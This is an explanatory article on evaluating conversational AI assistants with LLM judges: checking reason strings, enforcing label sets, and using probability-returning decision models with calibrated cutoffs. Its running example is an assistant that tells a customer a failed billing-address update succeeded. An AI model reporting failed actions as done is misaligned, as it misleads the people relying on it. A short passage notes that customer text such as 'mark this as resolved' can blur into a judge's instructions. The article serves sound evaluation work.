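A single reason string often mixes claims about the conversation with claims about what affected the score. In the running example, a judge might give a low score and write that the assistant asked for the address again at turn 4 and confirmed an update that had failed at turn 6. It might add that the false confirmation weighed most heavily and that the polite tone made no difference.

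| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Turn 4 asks again for the address | Read turns 1 and 4 |
| The update confirmed at turn 6 failed | Read turn 6 and the tool record |
| The false confirmation weighed most heavily | Change it and judge again |
| The polite tone made no difference | Change the tone and judge again |

Anyone with the transcript and the tool record can settle the first two. The others are about why the judge responded as it did, which no one can confirm by reading. The judge can't reliably report how it produced its output, so asking it to confirm its reason only produces more text of the same kind.

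Checking the facts catches reasons that are fluent but false. One such reason for the running example is "The assistant told the customer that the billing update had failed but offered no other way to change the address." It mentions a real error and makes a sensible criticism, but turn 6 shows that the assistant never told the customer about the error. A developer who trusted this reason might give the assistant an alternative procedure for failed updates without stopping it from reporting failures as successes.

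An accurate but incomplete reason is harder to catch. Suppose the reason is "The assistant asks for the new billing address at turn 4, although the customer gave it in the first message." A reader who checks turns 1 and 4 will confirm the fault and may stop there, missing the false claim at turn 6. Finding what a reason leaves out requires reading the rest of the conversation or comparing the reason with a list of what it should cover. Phoenix's completeness check includes intentions in its explanation, which a developer can compare with the customer's messages to see whether the judge missed one.

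Having another model do the check is risky if the question it is given is too narrow. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested 20 models on explaining why rule systems had denied a request. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough for a denial. The model cited only the assets. That was correct, but the family would still be turned down if it reduced its assets and reapplied.

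Three judge models then rated samples of these explanations. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. Arunkumar V measured how well the ratings separated explanations that could lead to a different decision from those that could not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The correctness ratings reached 0.56 to 0.62. When the judges were asked whether changing exactly the facts in the explanation would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna reached 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B only 0.67. A developer could similarly ask a judge whether the conversation would pass if the assistant had avoided only the faults in the reason string. But conversations lack the exact rules that supplied the answer key in this experiment, so people would first have to check how well the judge answers that question.

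### Changing the cited fact and judging again

Testing a reason string's claims about why the judge gave a score requires an experiment. The developer changes only the fact the judge cited, reruns the metric and checks whether the score changes. Arunkumar V mentions a test of this kind by Pawar and colleagues (2026), who changed single factors that a model had cited for its decisions.

In the running example, the developer could rewrite turn 4 so that the assistant confirms 14 Alder Road instead of asking for the address. Turn 5 would then need a small change, because the customer would otherwise repeat the address for no reason. To test the effect of the false claim, the developer could have the assistant report the error at turn 6. If the developer instead changed the tool record to show a successful update, the claim would become true but the request would also be completed, so a higher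 score wouldn't show which of the two had mattered.

Scores vary between runs, so one comparison isn't enough. The developer should score each version perhaps ten times with the same model, settings and evaluation steps, and make sure the tool isn't returning a stored score. It also helps to test an edit that should have no effect, such as changing a street name throughout. If that edit moves the average by 0.1, a change of 0.1 after editing the cited fact is little evidence that the fact affected the score.

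Suppose `ConversationalGEval` returns the accurate but incomplete reason about turn 4, and the edited versions produce these invented averages:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 |
| Turn 4 no longer asks for the address | 0.2 |
| Turn 6 reports the error | 0.5 |
| Both changes | 0.7 |

The repeated question lowers the score, but the first edit alone leaves it at 0.2 because the false claim in turn 6 is enough to keep it there. Once the false claim is removed, the same edit raises the score from 0.5 to 0.7. The false claim has the larger effect, although it doesn't appear in the reason string.

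This pattern can be common. In six of Arunkumar V's seven rule systems, in at least 95% of cases where several independent reasons applied, citing a single correct one was not enough to reverse the decision. An unchanged score is therefore weak evidence against a reason if the conversation has other faults. The problem is worse with labels, which can stay the same when a score would change. If an assistant leaves two of five requests unfinished and the developer repairs one, DeepEval's completeness score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, but Phoenix's label stays `incomplete`.

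If the score does move, the cited fact matters to this judge. The reason string still may not describe how the judge reached the score, because another feature of the reply may have changed along with the fact. For example, an honest reply at turn 6 will probably be longer than the original. The developer can test for this by lengthening the original reply without changing its meaning, much as Tapwal and colleagues padded their summaries. If the longer reply also scores higher and the reason string still mentions only honesty, the reason is at least partly unfaithful.

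### The case for asking for reasons

Reasons can still help a reviewer check a score. If the reason string gives a turn number in a 40-turn conversation, the reviewer can confirm the fault by reading a few messages. Arize's *Evals With Explanations* also describes explanations as very useful for debugging evaluations. When a reason misstates the criterion or overlooks the tool record, a developer can see what to fix in the prompt. Arize gives no measurement of the time saved, and reading only the cited turns will help a reviewer confirm faults faster but not find those the reason omits.

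The evidence that judges score more accurately when they explain first is modest. *A Better LLM Evaluator for Text Generation* (2024) compared prompts that asked for a score alone, a score followed by reasons, and reasons followed by a score. The order changed how some models scored dialogues, even when their reasons were similar, but the changed scores were not necessarily more accurate. The study suggests that writing reasons first may help a judge follow the task's requirements. Arize reports that on simpler tasks, step-by-step reasoning does not improve a judge's agreement with people and may even reduce it, and that some of its apparent benefit may come from better-written prompts. It advises developers to write detailed instructions instead of adding a phrase such as "think step by step".

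What the judge has to write in the reason string probably matters more than where the string appears. Tapwal and colleagues found that a list of criteria gave little protection, but requiring quotations before any verdict gave much more. For conversations, the judge would copy the relevant words, with turn numbers and tool results, before scoring. A reviewer can then search the transcript for each quotation, and any that are missing reveal invented facts.

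Asking for every fault also helps with incomplete reasons. In Arunkumar V's experiment, adding one sentence that asked for every applicable rule raised the share of explanations that could lead to a different decision. The share rose by 14 to 61 percentage points in all 14 open models that had room to improve. The explanations also became longer, and most of the smaller models cited more facts irrelevant to the decision, so a reviewer would have more claims to check.

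## Closed label sets: how they are declared and enforced

Reason strings are hard to count because a judge can describe the same fault in different words each time. Developers who want to sort conversations therefore often give the judge a closed label set, a fixed list of answers it must choose from. *Classification*, a guide from the structured-output company dottxt, uses support tickets to show why the list needs enforcing. Without enforcement, a model might label the same kind of ticket "Billing", "billing", "billing issue" or "BILLING", and a program that counts labels would report four categories.

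### Declaring the list

A developer has to declare at least the label names. Phoenix takes them in the `choices` setting. According to Arize, this can be a plain list, such as "relevant" and "irrelevant", or a list that assigns each name a score. With a plain list, the result has a label but no score.

A label's name does not fully define it. If a list for the running example includes `unfinished_request`, the judge still has to decide whether that covers a request the assistant politely refused. Phoenix also accepts a description for each label, but Arize advises against this form because models do not follow it reliably, so definitions are safer in the prompt. In DeepEval, a non-binary judgement node is the step in a decision graph that chooses among several named outcomes. It has no field for definitions, so the node's question has to explain what counts as "Rude".

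The choices in OpenEvals are numbers, such as 0, 0.5 and 1. According to OpenEvals, the prompt must explain what each number means, and its ready-made prompts do not. A developer who adds 0.5 to one of those prompts will get valid scores with no agreed meaning. In MLflow, developers can declare a custom judge's allowed answers as a Python `Literal`, a type that lists its permitted values.

The developer also decides whether the judge may give several answers. Phoenix's classifier returns one label, and a DeepEval node follows one outcome. *Conversation Scorecard Evaluator Result*, from the customer service software company Intercom, describes a record with one main value, such as "pass", and a list of structured reasons that can have several entries.

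Tools enforce these lists in four main ways, from the loosest to the strictest:

| What the tool does | Example | An answer outside the list |
|---|---|---|
| Names the labels in the prompt | Microsoft's reason codes | Enters the results as written |
| Searches the reply for a label | Phoenix's older "rails" | Becomes `NOT_PARSABLE` |
| Checks the answer and rejects it if necessary | Phoenix's code evaluators | Causes an error |
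| Restricts what the judge can generate | dottxt's structured output | Cannot occur |

### Labels that exist only in the prompt

Microsoft's .NET evaluation library includes `RelevanceTruthAndCompletenessEvaluator`, which has a judge rate a reply from 1 to 5 for relevance, truth and completeness. For each rating, the judge also writes its reasoning and picks labels called reason codes, such as `truth_reason_outdated_information`. The prompt defines 19 codes.

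The evaluator grades only the last reply. In the running example, it would treat turn 6 as the reply, turn 5 as the user's query and turns 1 to 4 as the history. The judge would receive the repeated question at turn 4 but wouldn't rate it.

The prompt in *RelevanceTruthAndCompletenessEvaluator.cs* also tells the judge to rate completeness regardless of truth. If the user asked for a fix, a reply that claims to have fixed everything gets full marks, whether or not the fix works. A judge that treated the address change the same way could give turn 6 a 5 for completeness. The code list should be empty for a 5, so the completeness codes would show no fault. The false claim could still appear under truth, but only if the history included the failed billing call.

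The codes classify the judge's reasoning, and only indirectly the reply. After writing its reasoning, the judge has to record whether each category appears in it. If a reply has two faults but the reasoning mentions only one, the judge should leave out the code for the other. A count of these codes therefore measures how often each category appears in the judge's reasoning.

The ten-entry list of completeness codes mistakenly includes `completeness_reason_failed_to_change_code` twice and omits `completeness_reason_lazy_unopinionated`. The prompt defines the missing code a few lines later, for replies in which the assistant claims not to know and offers no way forward. A judge can use that code only if it follows the definitions rather than the list, so the number of "lazy" replies in a report may depend on which part of the prompt the judge followed. DeepEval would have caught the repetition,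 because its graphs reject a node whose outcomes do not have unique names.

Microsoft's request to the judge's provider specifies JSON output but includes no schema to define the fields and their permitted values. The sample JSON in the prompt has a trailing comma, which strict JSON does not allow. The settings in Microsoft's *JsonSerialization\SerializerContext.cs* accept such commas, so a judge that copies the sample exactly causes no error. If the software can't parse the reply for some other reason, it calls a repair function and tries once more. If that fails too, it records an error and an inconclusive rating.

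None of these steps compares a code with the list. After reading the reply, the evaluator joins the codes with semicolons and stores them in a metadata field called `Rationales`. The class that holds the parsed reply could still check the codes, but this is unlikely. pub.dev's *RelevanceTruthAndCompletenessRating class* documents another developer's translation of that class into Dart. The translation stores the codes as ordinary text, and its only listed check is whether the scores fall between 1 and 5. Microsoft's *IntentResolutionRating.cs*, a similar class for another evaluator, checks for required fields and the same score range.

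A misspelled or invented code would therefore almost certainly reach the results. A script that counts codes would show it as a new category and undercount the intended one. The script also has to split the text at the semicolons first, or it will count each combination of codes as a separate category. Anyone who averages the scores should also leave out inconclusive ratings, since the similar Microsoft class scores them 0 on a scale that starts at 1.

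The codes suit some assistants better than others. Four of the ten completeness codes concern program code that is missing, generic, incomplete or unchanged, so an online shop using this evaluator would probably find many of its support conversations labeled `completeness_reason_other`.

### Searching the reply for a label

The permitted labels in Phoenix's older classification function, `llm_classify`, are called rails. The judge can reply in free text, and the function searches the reply for a rail. According to a support bot on Arize's community forum, the function returns a label if it finds exactly one, and `NOT_PARSABLE` if it finds none or several.

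Text matching is fragile. A simple search for "correct" also matches "incorrect", so it finds both labels in a reply that says only "incorrect". The user who had asked the bot for help first used those two labels for a judge that compared scripts in two programming languages, and got `NOT_PARSABLE` most of the time. The user then switched to "green" and "red" and told the judge to reply with a single word, but a reply of "red" still produced `NOT_PARSABLE`. Others in the thread suspected a hidden space or punctuation mark. The user had also left explanations switched on, which conflicts with the one-word instruction, but nobody in the thread established the cause.

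A log message from Arize lists three common causes of a NOT_PARSABLE result. Function calling, a feature that makes a model return its answer in named fields, may be off. The judge may run out of tokens during the explanation, before it writes the label. Or the explanation may mention both labels. Arize's *How do I resolve Phoenix Evals showing NOT_PARSABLE?* recommends raising the token limit and checking the logs for replies that were cut off because of their length.

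Two of these causes are more likely in difficult conversations. A judge probably writes a longer explanation when there is more to consider and mentions both labels more often when the case is close. If a team drops the `NOT_PARSABLE` results, the remaining conversations may be easier than average.

Suppose a judge evaluates 100 conversations and returns 60 `complete`, 30 `incomplete` and 10 `NOT_PARSABLE`. The share of incomplete conversations is 30% if the team divides by all 100, and 33% if it divides by the 90 with a usable label. Depending on what the judge would have answered for the other ten, the share could be anywhere from 30% to 40%. Readers can work this out if the report gives all three counts.

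Unparsed results also affect tests of the judge. Arize's *LLM Evaluations* includes an example that compares the labels from `llm_classify` with reference labels. If the reference label is "relevant" and the function returns `NOT_PARSABLE`, the comparison counts a relevant document as missed, as if the judge had answered "irrelevant". A developer might then rewrite the criterion even though the token limit caused the error.

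Phoenix has since deprecated `llm_classify`. A copy of its migration guide on Glama directs developers to `create_classifier`, which uses `choices`.

### Rejecting an answer and trying again

A tool can also reject any label that isn't on the declared list. Phoenix does this for code evaluators, which are checks that developers write as programs and run on Phoenix's server. According to Arize, the evaluation ends in an error unless the label exactly matches a permitted value. When the developer had declared no list, Phoenix used to silently turn some malformed results into labels, which hid setup mistakes, but it now rejects those results.

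Rejected answers still have to be counted under some category. Elsewhere in Microsoft's code, one metric's value must be a system of measurement. If the value isn't on the list, a check marks the result as both inconclusive and failed. A team that counts failures would then blame the assistant for an answer that the software could not interpret. Intercom's record omits a value's readable name when the system can't find it, so a count by name would miss that conversation.

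Many tools retry after an error. When Phoenix evaluates a table of conversations, it retries up to ten times by default. If the errors continue, it stops the whole run unless the developer has told it to carry on. Retrying makes sense when a provider is briefly unavailable, but it can hide useful information when the problem is the judge's answer.

Suppose the developer left the tool record out of the running example, and the judge may answer only `complete` or `incomplete`. Left to itself, this judge would write "cannot tell" 50% of the time, `complete` 30% and `incomplete` 20%. If the tool rejects "cannot tell" and asks again until it gets a permitted label, the chance of each label becomes:

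p(label after retries) = p(label) / (sum of p over all permitted labels)

Among answers that are valid labels, `complete` has probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6 and `incomplete` has probability 0.4. With one attempt and ten independent retries, the chance that every answer is "cannot tell" is 0.5¹¹, or about 1 in 2,000. The tool would therefore return a label for nearly every such conversation, and the results would not show that the judge's most common answer was "cannot tell".

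This calculation assumes that the judge's answers vary between attempts. A judge that always chooses the most probable token will tend to repeat an invalid answer, so the tool may make eleven calls and still have no label.

### Restricting what the judge can write

The strictest method restricts the judge's answer as it is being written. Before each token, the software rules out every token that could not lead to a permitted answer, and the model chooses from the rest. dottxt's guide uses an enum, the part of a schema that lists a field's permitted values. If the list is `billing`, `technical`, `account` and `shipping`, the model can't write "billing issue", so the label needs no cleanup.

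Phoenix's newer `choices` and OpenEvals both require a judge model that supports structured output or, in Phoenix's case, tool calling. The model's provider determines how strictly the label list is enforced. Some providers restrict generation to the schema, while others only show the model the schema, which it usually follows. Changing the judge's provider may therefore change the enforcement even if the list stays the same.

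According to DeepEval's documentation, its non-binary node constrains the judge to the outcomes the developer declares. The documentation doesn't explain how, or what happens if the judge returns something else. The graph can only follow a declared outcome, so any other answer would match no branch. A node is also valid with only one outcome. If a developer declared only "Rude", a judge held to that list would have to label every conversation "Rude".

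Restricting the judge's output to the declared labels can change which label it picks. If every label is a single token, the probabilities change as in the formula for retries. The effect is harder to predict for longer labels, because the software applies the restriction one token at a time and the model can't change tokens it has already produced.

Suppose the list contains `wrong_product`, `wrong_price` and `unfinished_request`. The judge has noticed the false claim in the running example and, without restrictions, would most likely write `wrong_status`, which is not on the list:

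| Answer | Probability without restriction | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| `wrong_status` | 45% | No |
| `unfinished_request` | 40% | Yes |
| `wrong_product` | 3% | Yes |
| `wrong_price` | 2% | Yes |
| Anything else | 10% | No |

If "wrong" and "unfinished" are single tokens, "wrong" has a probability of 45 + 3 + 2 = 50%, against 40% for "unfinished", so a judge that always takes the most probable token begins with "wrong". The software then blocks "status", which leaves "product" and "price", and the judge outputs `wrong_product`, a label that originally had a probability of 3%. If the tool had let the judge finish, rejected `wrong_status` and tried again, the most likely result would have been `unfinished_request`, at 40 / 45, or 89%.

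This example is invented. Developers can reduce the risk with any list by showing the judge all the labels in the prompt, which makes it less likely to start writing something else. Starting each label with a different word also helps, as does including a label for faults the list does not cover.

The order of the labels can also matter, because the list is part of the judge's prompt. A developer can test this by judging the same 100 conversations twice with the usual order and once with the order reversed. The two identical runs show how many labels change by chance. If 4 labels differ between those runs and 12 differ when the order is reversed, the order probably accounts for about 8 of the 12. The same method can test the effect of enforcing the list, by comparing a run that enforces it with one that lets the judge answer freely.

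A schema can also set the order of the fields, which matters because evidence written after a label can't have influenced it. dottxt's schema requires one to three pieces of evidence with every label. Its guide presents this evidence as the basis for the classification, but its example puts the label first.

The schema also requires each piece of evidence to be between 10 and 160 characters long. The software can enforce the length but can't check whether the evidence is true. Because at least one piece is required, a judge has to write something even when it finds nothing to cite.

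### When no label fits

A successful restriction guarantees that the label is on the list, not that it is correct, and it can make a wrong label harder to notice. An off-list answer such as "billing issue" at least shows that the judge did not follow the instructions. If the judge writes `shipping` for a billing complaint, the label is valid and is counted in the totals with no sign of a mistake.

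Label lists often lack a label for ordinary cases. If the only labels for failure type are `forgotten_information`, `false_claim` and `unfinished_request`, a judge restricted to the list has to assign a failure to every conversation, even those that went well. A developer can avoid this by adding a label such as `no_failure`, or by sending the judge only conversations that have already failed another check.

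"Other" means the judge has found a fault that isn't on the list, such as an assistant insulting the customer, while "cannot tell" means the judge lacks the evidence to decide. If the developer leaves the tool record out of the running example, "cannot tell" is the right answer to whether the assistant updated the address. Phoenix's completeness check has no "cannot tell" label, and under the rule Arize used to test it, the correct label in such a case is `complete`. Phoenix's other ready-made judges also offer just two labels each, such as "correct" and "incorrect".

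If a developer adds only "other" as a fallback label, the judge may use it both for faults outside the list and for cases where it lacks the evidence to choose a label. A fault outside the list may need a new label, but if evidence is lacking, the developer should give the judge more of the record.

dottxt's schema makes "other" more informative by requiring a second field, `other_label`, in which the model names the category in 3 to 60 characters. dottxt recommends reading these names from time to time and adding the frequent ones to the list. The field is open text, so the problem with "Billing" and "billing issue" returns there, but a person can group a few dozen names by hand. After adding a label, the team should judge the older conversations again. Otherwise the new category will appear to have started on the day the list changed.

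A judge may overuse these extra labels, choosing "cannot tell" for a conversation it could have classified with more care, or "other" when a definition on the list is unclear. If either label becomes common, a person should read a sample of those conversations before anyone changes the list or the assistant.

### Overlapping labels and several defects

Even a complete list gives unstable counts if two labels cover the same fault. Microsoft's prompt has a relevance code for replies that serve the wrong intent. It also has a truth code, `truth_reason_misleading_incorrectforintent`, for replies that are true but irrelevant to what the user wanted, even though the judge is instructed to rate truth regardless of relevance. If an assistant explains what JSON is to a user who wanted to convert a JSON file, one judge could record only a relevance fault and another could record both a relevance fault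 and a truth fault, each using codes that the prompt defines.

Even when the labels are distinct, a judge that may give only one label can't fully describe a conversation with several defects. In the running example, it could accurately name any of the three defects, but it would omit the other two. Across 20 conversations like this one, a judge that always picks `false_claim` would report 20 false claims and no unfinished requests, while a judge that always picks `unfinished_request` would report the reverse. The developer would conclude from the first report that the assistant's honesty needs work, and from the second that its task handling does.

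A rule for choosing, such as "pick the defect that harms the customer most", makes the judges more consistent. It doesn't recover the defects they don't pick, so the less harmful types will always look rarer than they are.

Allowing several labels per conversation solves this, but percentages can then be of conversations or of labels. If twenty conversations each have the same three defects, the judge produces 60 labels, and each defect occurs in 100% of the conversations but makes up a third of the labels. A chart should state which percentage it shows. A missing label is also ambiguous, because the judge may have ruled the defect out or never considered it.

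The developer can remove that doubt by asking a separate question about each failure type, with "yes", "no" and "cannot tell" as the answers. In Phoenix this means one classifier per type, which requires more calls to the judge. Each classifier also needs its own name, because Phoenix writes scores with the same name to the same column, and the later result overwrites the earlier one.

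## Judges that return probabilities and no reason

Asking a separate question about each failure type multiplies the calls a team pays for. Since autumn 2026, developers have been able to ask these questions more cheaply with a decision model, which takes a text, a question and a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for each answer. It writes no text, so it gives no reason string.

The AI company TypeSafe released a decision model called Jev in mid-September 2026. Bennett's *Decision model benchmark* (2026) reports that about ten other companies released something similar within a few weeks. OpenAI's version, the Decisions API, appeared in early October, and OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced its general release on October 22.

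*Language Models for Text Classification* (Raschka, 2026) describes Jev as essentially a text classifier, and sorting text into categories is an old task in machine learning. LLMs can do the same work, but they are slower and more expensive. Raschka doubts that Jev would beat a classifier built for one narrow task, but Jev has the advantage of handling many different questions.

### How a decision model answers

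An LLM has to run once for every token it writes. In an example from *Build your own decision model* (Tahir, 2026), a short structured reply takes 11 passes, while a decision model needs one. Tahir imitates a decision model with a small open LLM by blocking every token except the letters A to E and taking the most probable one, so the answer is always one of the five letters, though it can still be wrong.

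Tahir also points out that, without further training, the probabilities probably show how sure the model is of the next token, not how likely the answer is to be correct. Asking an LLM to state its confidence doesn't help much, because it generates "90% confident" the way it generates any other text. According to *Jev's Architecture Unmasked* (Hume, 2026), Jev reads its probabilities from the model's internal representations, and TypeSafe trains them against outcomes. TypeSafe has not published the design, so Hume tried to infer it from 10,000 test calls.

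Jev and the Decisions API accept the same three types of question, as Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, notes. The responses in this table are invented:

| Type | Question about the running example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Did the assistant report a failed action as completed? | 0.94 |
| Choice | Which defect harms the customer most? | `false_claim` 0.55, `unfinished_request` 0.41, `forgotten_information` 0.04 |
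| Score | How many requests did the assistant complete? (0 = none, 1 = some, 2 = all) | 0.9 |

For a yes/no question, the number is the probability of "yes". For a choice question, the model divides the probability among the options. For a score question, the levels are ordered, and the result can fall between two of them.

Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) shows Jev's answers about a real request of this kind, a support ticket from a customer whose payouts kept failing. Jev chose the billing team with a probability of 0.97 and put 0.07 on the customer wanting a refund. To rate the customer's frustration, it had four levels from "Calm" to "Angry". It put 0.66 on the third, "Frustrated", and returned an expected level of 2.34. If the levels count up from 0, that is the average with the remaining 0.34 on "Angry":

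expected level = 0.66 × 2 + 0.34 × 3 = 2.34

This is a weighted average like G-Eval's, but the developer also sees how much probability the chosen level received. They can therefore tell an even split between two distant levels from a firm rating in the middle.

One request can contain many questions about the same text. OpenAI allows up to 400, according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026). For the running example, a developer could ask about each of the three defects separately and might get 0.93, 0.88 and 0.95. These probabilities don't have to add up to 1 because they answer separate questions. If the developer instead asked which of the three defects the conversation has, the probabilities would have to add up to 1, and the model might return 0.31, 0.33 and 0.36. Those scores look like uncertainty, although all three defects are present.

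Neither company charges for output. Willison lists input prices of 4.2 cents per million tokens for Jev and 10 cents for OpenAI. At those prices, judging 1,000 conversations of 3,000 tokens each costs about 13 cents with Jev and 30 cents with OpenAI, not counting the questions. Jev answered the support ticket in 0.45 seconds, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, an LLM, took 1.38 seconds. TypeSafe's founder reports a much larger speed advantage over frontier models, 40 to 200 times. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) calls this class of model "System One".

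### Decision models in DeepEval and Phoenix

DeepEval has three evaluation modes. The default, `llm`, uses an LLM throughout. In `hybrid` mode, the LLM extracts the material, such as the list of requests, and Jev makes the decisions. `system_one` mode uses Jev alone where the metric allows it. Decision graphs can include steps that write text, such as a summary, so `system_one` works the same way as `hybrid` for them.

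When a graph reaches a yes/no question in these modes, DeepEval treats a probability of 0.5 or more as "yes". The score then depends only on which branch the graph follows. If "yes" earns 10 points and "no" earns none, a probability of 0.51 produces a score of 1.0 and 0.49 produces 0. This cutoff is separate from the metric's pass threshold, and DeepEval's documented graph settings don't include a way to change it.

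If a call to Jev fails, the LLM decides instead, so one set of results can mix verdicts from two judges. Jev can also judge the LLM's summary instead of the conversation. If a summary of the running example repeats that the address is up to date but leaves out the billing error, Jev can't detect the false claim.

In Phoenix's TypeScript library, any classification check can run on a decision model from OpenAI, Google or TypeSafe. In a sample from Arize, the model judges the answer "Sydney" to a question about the capital of Australia. It returns the label `incorrect`, a score of 0, and probabilities of 0.98 for `incorrect` and 0.02 for `correct`. It also returns a confidence of 0.96, which in this case equals the difference between the two probabilities, so "confidence" does not necessarily mean the probability of the chosen label.

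Arize's commercial platform, AX, instead records the confidence in the winning answer as the score for a yes/no or choice question, according to the company's *Jev-as-a-judge*. If Jev is 95% confident that the assistant did not resolve the customer's request, AX records 0.95, while a Phoenix check that assigns 0 to an unresolved request records 0. Averaging the AX scores would measure how confident Jev was, so an assistant that failed every customer could have a high average.

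### What Phoenix's documentation warns about

Phoenix leaves the explanation empty when a decision model is the judge. It also sends the prompt as one block of plain text and drops the message roles, which mark each message as coming from the system, the user or the assistant.

The effect on a dialogue depends on how the developer builds the prompt. If the speakers' names are in the text, as in "Assistant: The billing address is now up to date", they still reach the judge. But if each turn is a separate message and only its role identifies the speaker, the judge receives six lines without speakers. It could then read the last line as the customer confirming that the change worked, and treat the false claim as evidence of success. Forgetting is also hard to judge without speakers, because the fault is that the assistant asked for something the *customer* had already said.

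Dropping the roles also removes the boundary between the judge's instructions and the conversation. A customer message such as "mark this as resolved" would appear in the same text as the criterion. Phoenix sends only text content, so developers who want the judge to see tool results should include them in that text under a clear heading.

Some models refuse certain questions, such as those that require inferring a sensitive attribute of a person. Phoenix then reports an error instead of a label. A check on whether the assistant accommodated customers with disabilities could therefore produce no labels for the conversations it was meant to cover.

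Decision models also can't work through a problem step by step. Arize considers them good at judgments that can be read straight from the text, such as relevance or tool choice, but unreliable where the answer needs a calculation. It also warns that their probabilities can be confidently wrong. If the shop's assistant quotes $35.75 for three $12.50 items with 10% off, the judge has to calculate 3 × 12.50 × 0.9 = 33.75 to catch the mistake. Arize recommends an LLM for such checks, though a few lines of code would be enough for this one.

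### Calibration

A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are right:

share of correct answers among those given probability p = p

Testing this requires conversations that people have already labeled. The developer groups them by the judge's probability and compares each group with the labels. In this invented test, the judge estimates the probability that a conversation contains an unfinished request:

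| Judge's probability | Conversations | Failures if calibrated | Failures people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

The judge is calibrated at 0.1 but overconfident at 0.6 and 0.9. Adding up its probabilities gives 85 failures, when people found 70.

Almeida explains "calibrated" as higher confidence meaning higher accuracy, which is a weaker property than calibration. The judge in the table has that property, since failures are more common at 0.9 than at 0.6, but its numbers are still too high. Calibration alone isn't enough, though. People found failures in 70 of the 200 conversations, so a judge that returned 0.35 every time would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't show which conversations failed.

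A judge can also be calibrated for one kind of question and overconfident for another, as Arize's warning about calculations suggests. Judging a whole conversation may require connecting a question with an earlier turn or comparing a claim with a tool record, so developers need to check the judge's probabilities on their own conversations.

### Choosing a cutoff

A team that wants a verdict also has to choose a cutoff above which a probability counts as a failure. Husain and Saha (2026) show in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* why the usual default of 0.5 can work badly. If a model gave every failed conversation 0.40 and every sound one 0.10, a cutoff of 0.30 would separate them perfectly, but the default would catch no failures.

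Husain and Saha compared six decision models on 100 logs from an apartment leasing assistant. People had labeled each log as a pass or a failure. Failures included failed bookings and missed handoffs to a person. The models received the same criteria, though Jev received a structured version, and each model returned a probability of failure for each log.

They measured precision, the share of flagged logs that really contain a failure, and recall, the share of real failures that the model flags. Recall is also called sensitivity. The F1 score combines the two:

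F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Lowering the cutoff usually raises recall and lowers precision. These invented results are for 100 conversations, 40 of which contain a failure:

| Cutoff | Flagged | Real failures among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 18 | 90% | 45% | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 42 | 34 | 81% | 85% | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 37 | 62% | 93% | 0.74 |

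With a cutoff of 0.5, the judge misses more than half the failures. Lowering the cutoff to 0.3 makes the judge far more useful without changing the model, the question or the probabilities.

Husain and Saha wanted at least 80% on both measures for an automatic alert. Perplexity's Decider, Liquid's d1-ultra and OpenAI's Decisions API could reach this with a suitable cutoff, but Jev, Liquid's smaller d1 and Cloudflare's Clef Flash could not. OpenAI's model separated failures from passes best. Tuning the cutoff for F1 helped d1 and Clef Flash more than the three that qualified, so the default cutoff had understated the weaker models' ability more.

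A hundred logs are enough to show that the default cutoff is a poor choice, but too few to rank similar models reliably. If 40 of the logs contained failures, a model with 80% recall would catch 32, and catching three fewer would lower its recall to 73%. With so few logs, a cutoff can also be too closely fitted to the ones used to choose it. Husain and Saha therefore recommend dividing the labeled logs into five parts, choosing the cutoff on four, measuring the result on the fifth, and repeating until each part has served as the test.

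The labels must also match the question the model is asked. Levin (2026), in *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai*, suggests using answers that an application already stores, such as which team resolved a support ticket, but only after checking that they are correct and fit the question. In the running example, the shop's database can show whether the address changed, so it is a good source of labels for unfinished requests. It is not a good source for false claims, because the old address would also still be there if the assistant had honestly said that it hadn't changed it.

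A cutoff applies only to the model and question wording it was set for. Bennett compared eight decision models and found the leaders closely matched in accuracy, but a badly phrased question made most of the eight reverse their answers. Developers should therefore settle the wording before they tune the cutoff. A new release from TypeSafe could also make an old cutoff unsuitable, because DeepEval uses `jev-latest` by default and AX always uses it. DeepEval lets developers name a specific model instead.

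### Doing without the reason string

Willison's *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (2026) argues that Jev is even more of a black box than an LLM. If Jev marks a message as spam, the developer can't see what in the message led to that result. Willison grants that an LLM's own justification may be neither useful nor accurate, and the experiments on unfaithful reasons support him. But even an unfaithful reason can point a reviewer to the right turn. If a judge returns only a 0.94 probability that a 40-turn conversation contains a false claim, the reviewer has to search the conversation for it.

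Almeida writes that Jev "can't hallucinate". Jev can't invent a quotation, because it doesn't write any, but it can still assign a probability of 0.98 to the wrong answer. If an LLM makes the same error, its reason string may reveal the mistake.

Developers can recover some of the lost detail by asking more questions. For example, they could ask about each of the assistant's replies separately and start reading where the probability of a fault is highest. Changing a suspected fault and judging the conversation again also becomes cheaper. Willison notes that hundreds or even thousands of trial prompts cost only a few cents with Jev. Developers can also see the effect of a change that leaves the label the same, such as an honest reply at turn 6 that lowers the probability of `incomplete` from 0.97 to 0.70.

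For large volumes, it is probably best to have a decision model screen every conversation and an LLM or a person read the flagged and uncertain ones. The software company Box uses the Decisions API similarly, to route business documents and send lower-confidence cases to reviewers. The model can be confident and wrong about a conversation it passes, so the team should also read a random sample of those. If an LLM writes reasons for the flagged conversations, they describe what the LLM found, which may not be why the decision model flagged them.

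### When the failure type is not on the list

In a choice question, the probabilities over the listed labels always add up to 1, even when none of the labels is right. They therefore show only how the labels compare with one another.

Suppose the assistant insults a customer, and the list contains only `unfinished_request`, `false_claim` and `forgotten_information`. A model free to name any fault might put 97% on an insult and divide the other 3% among the listed labels. Restricting it to the list rescales that 3%:

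| Label | Free to name any fault | Restricted to the list |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | 97% | not available |
| `unfinished_request` | 2.7% | 90% |
| `false_claim` | 0.2% | 7% |
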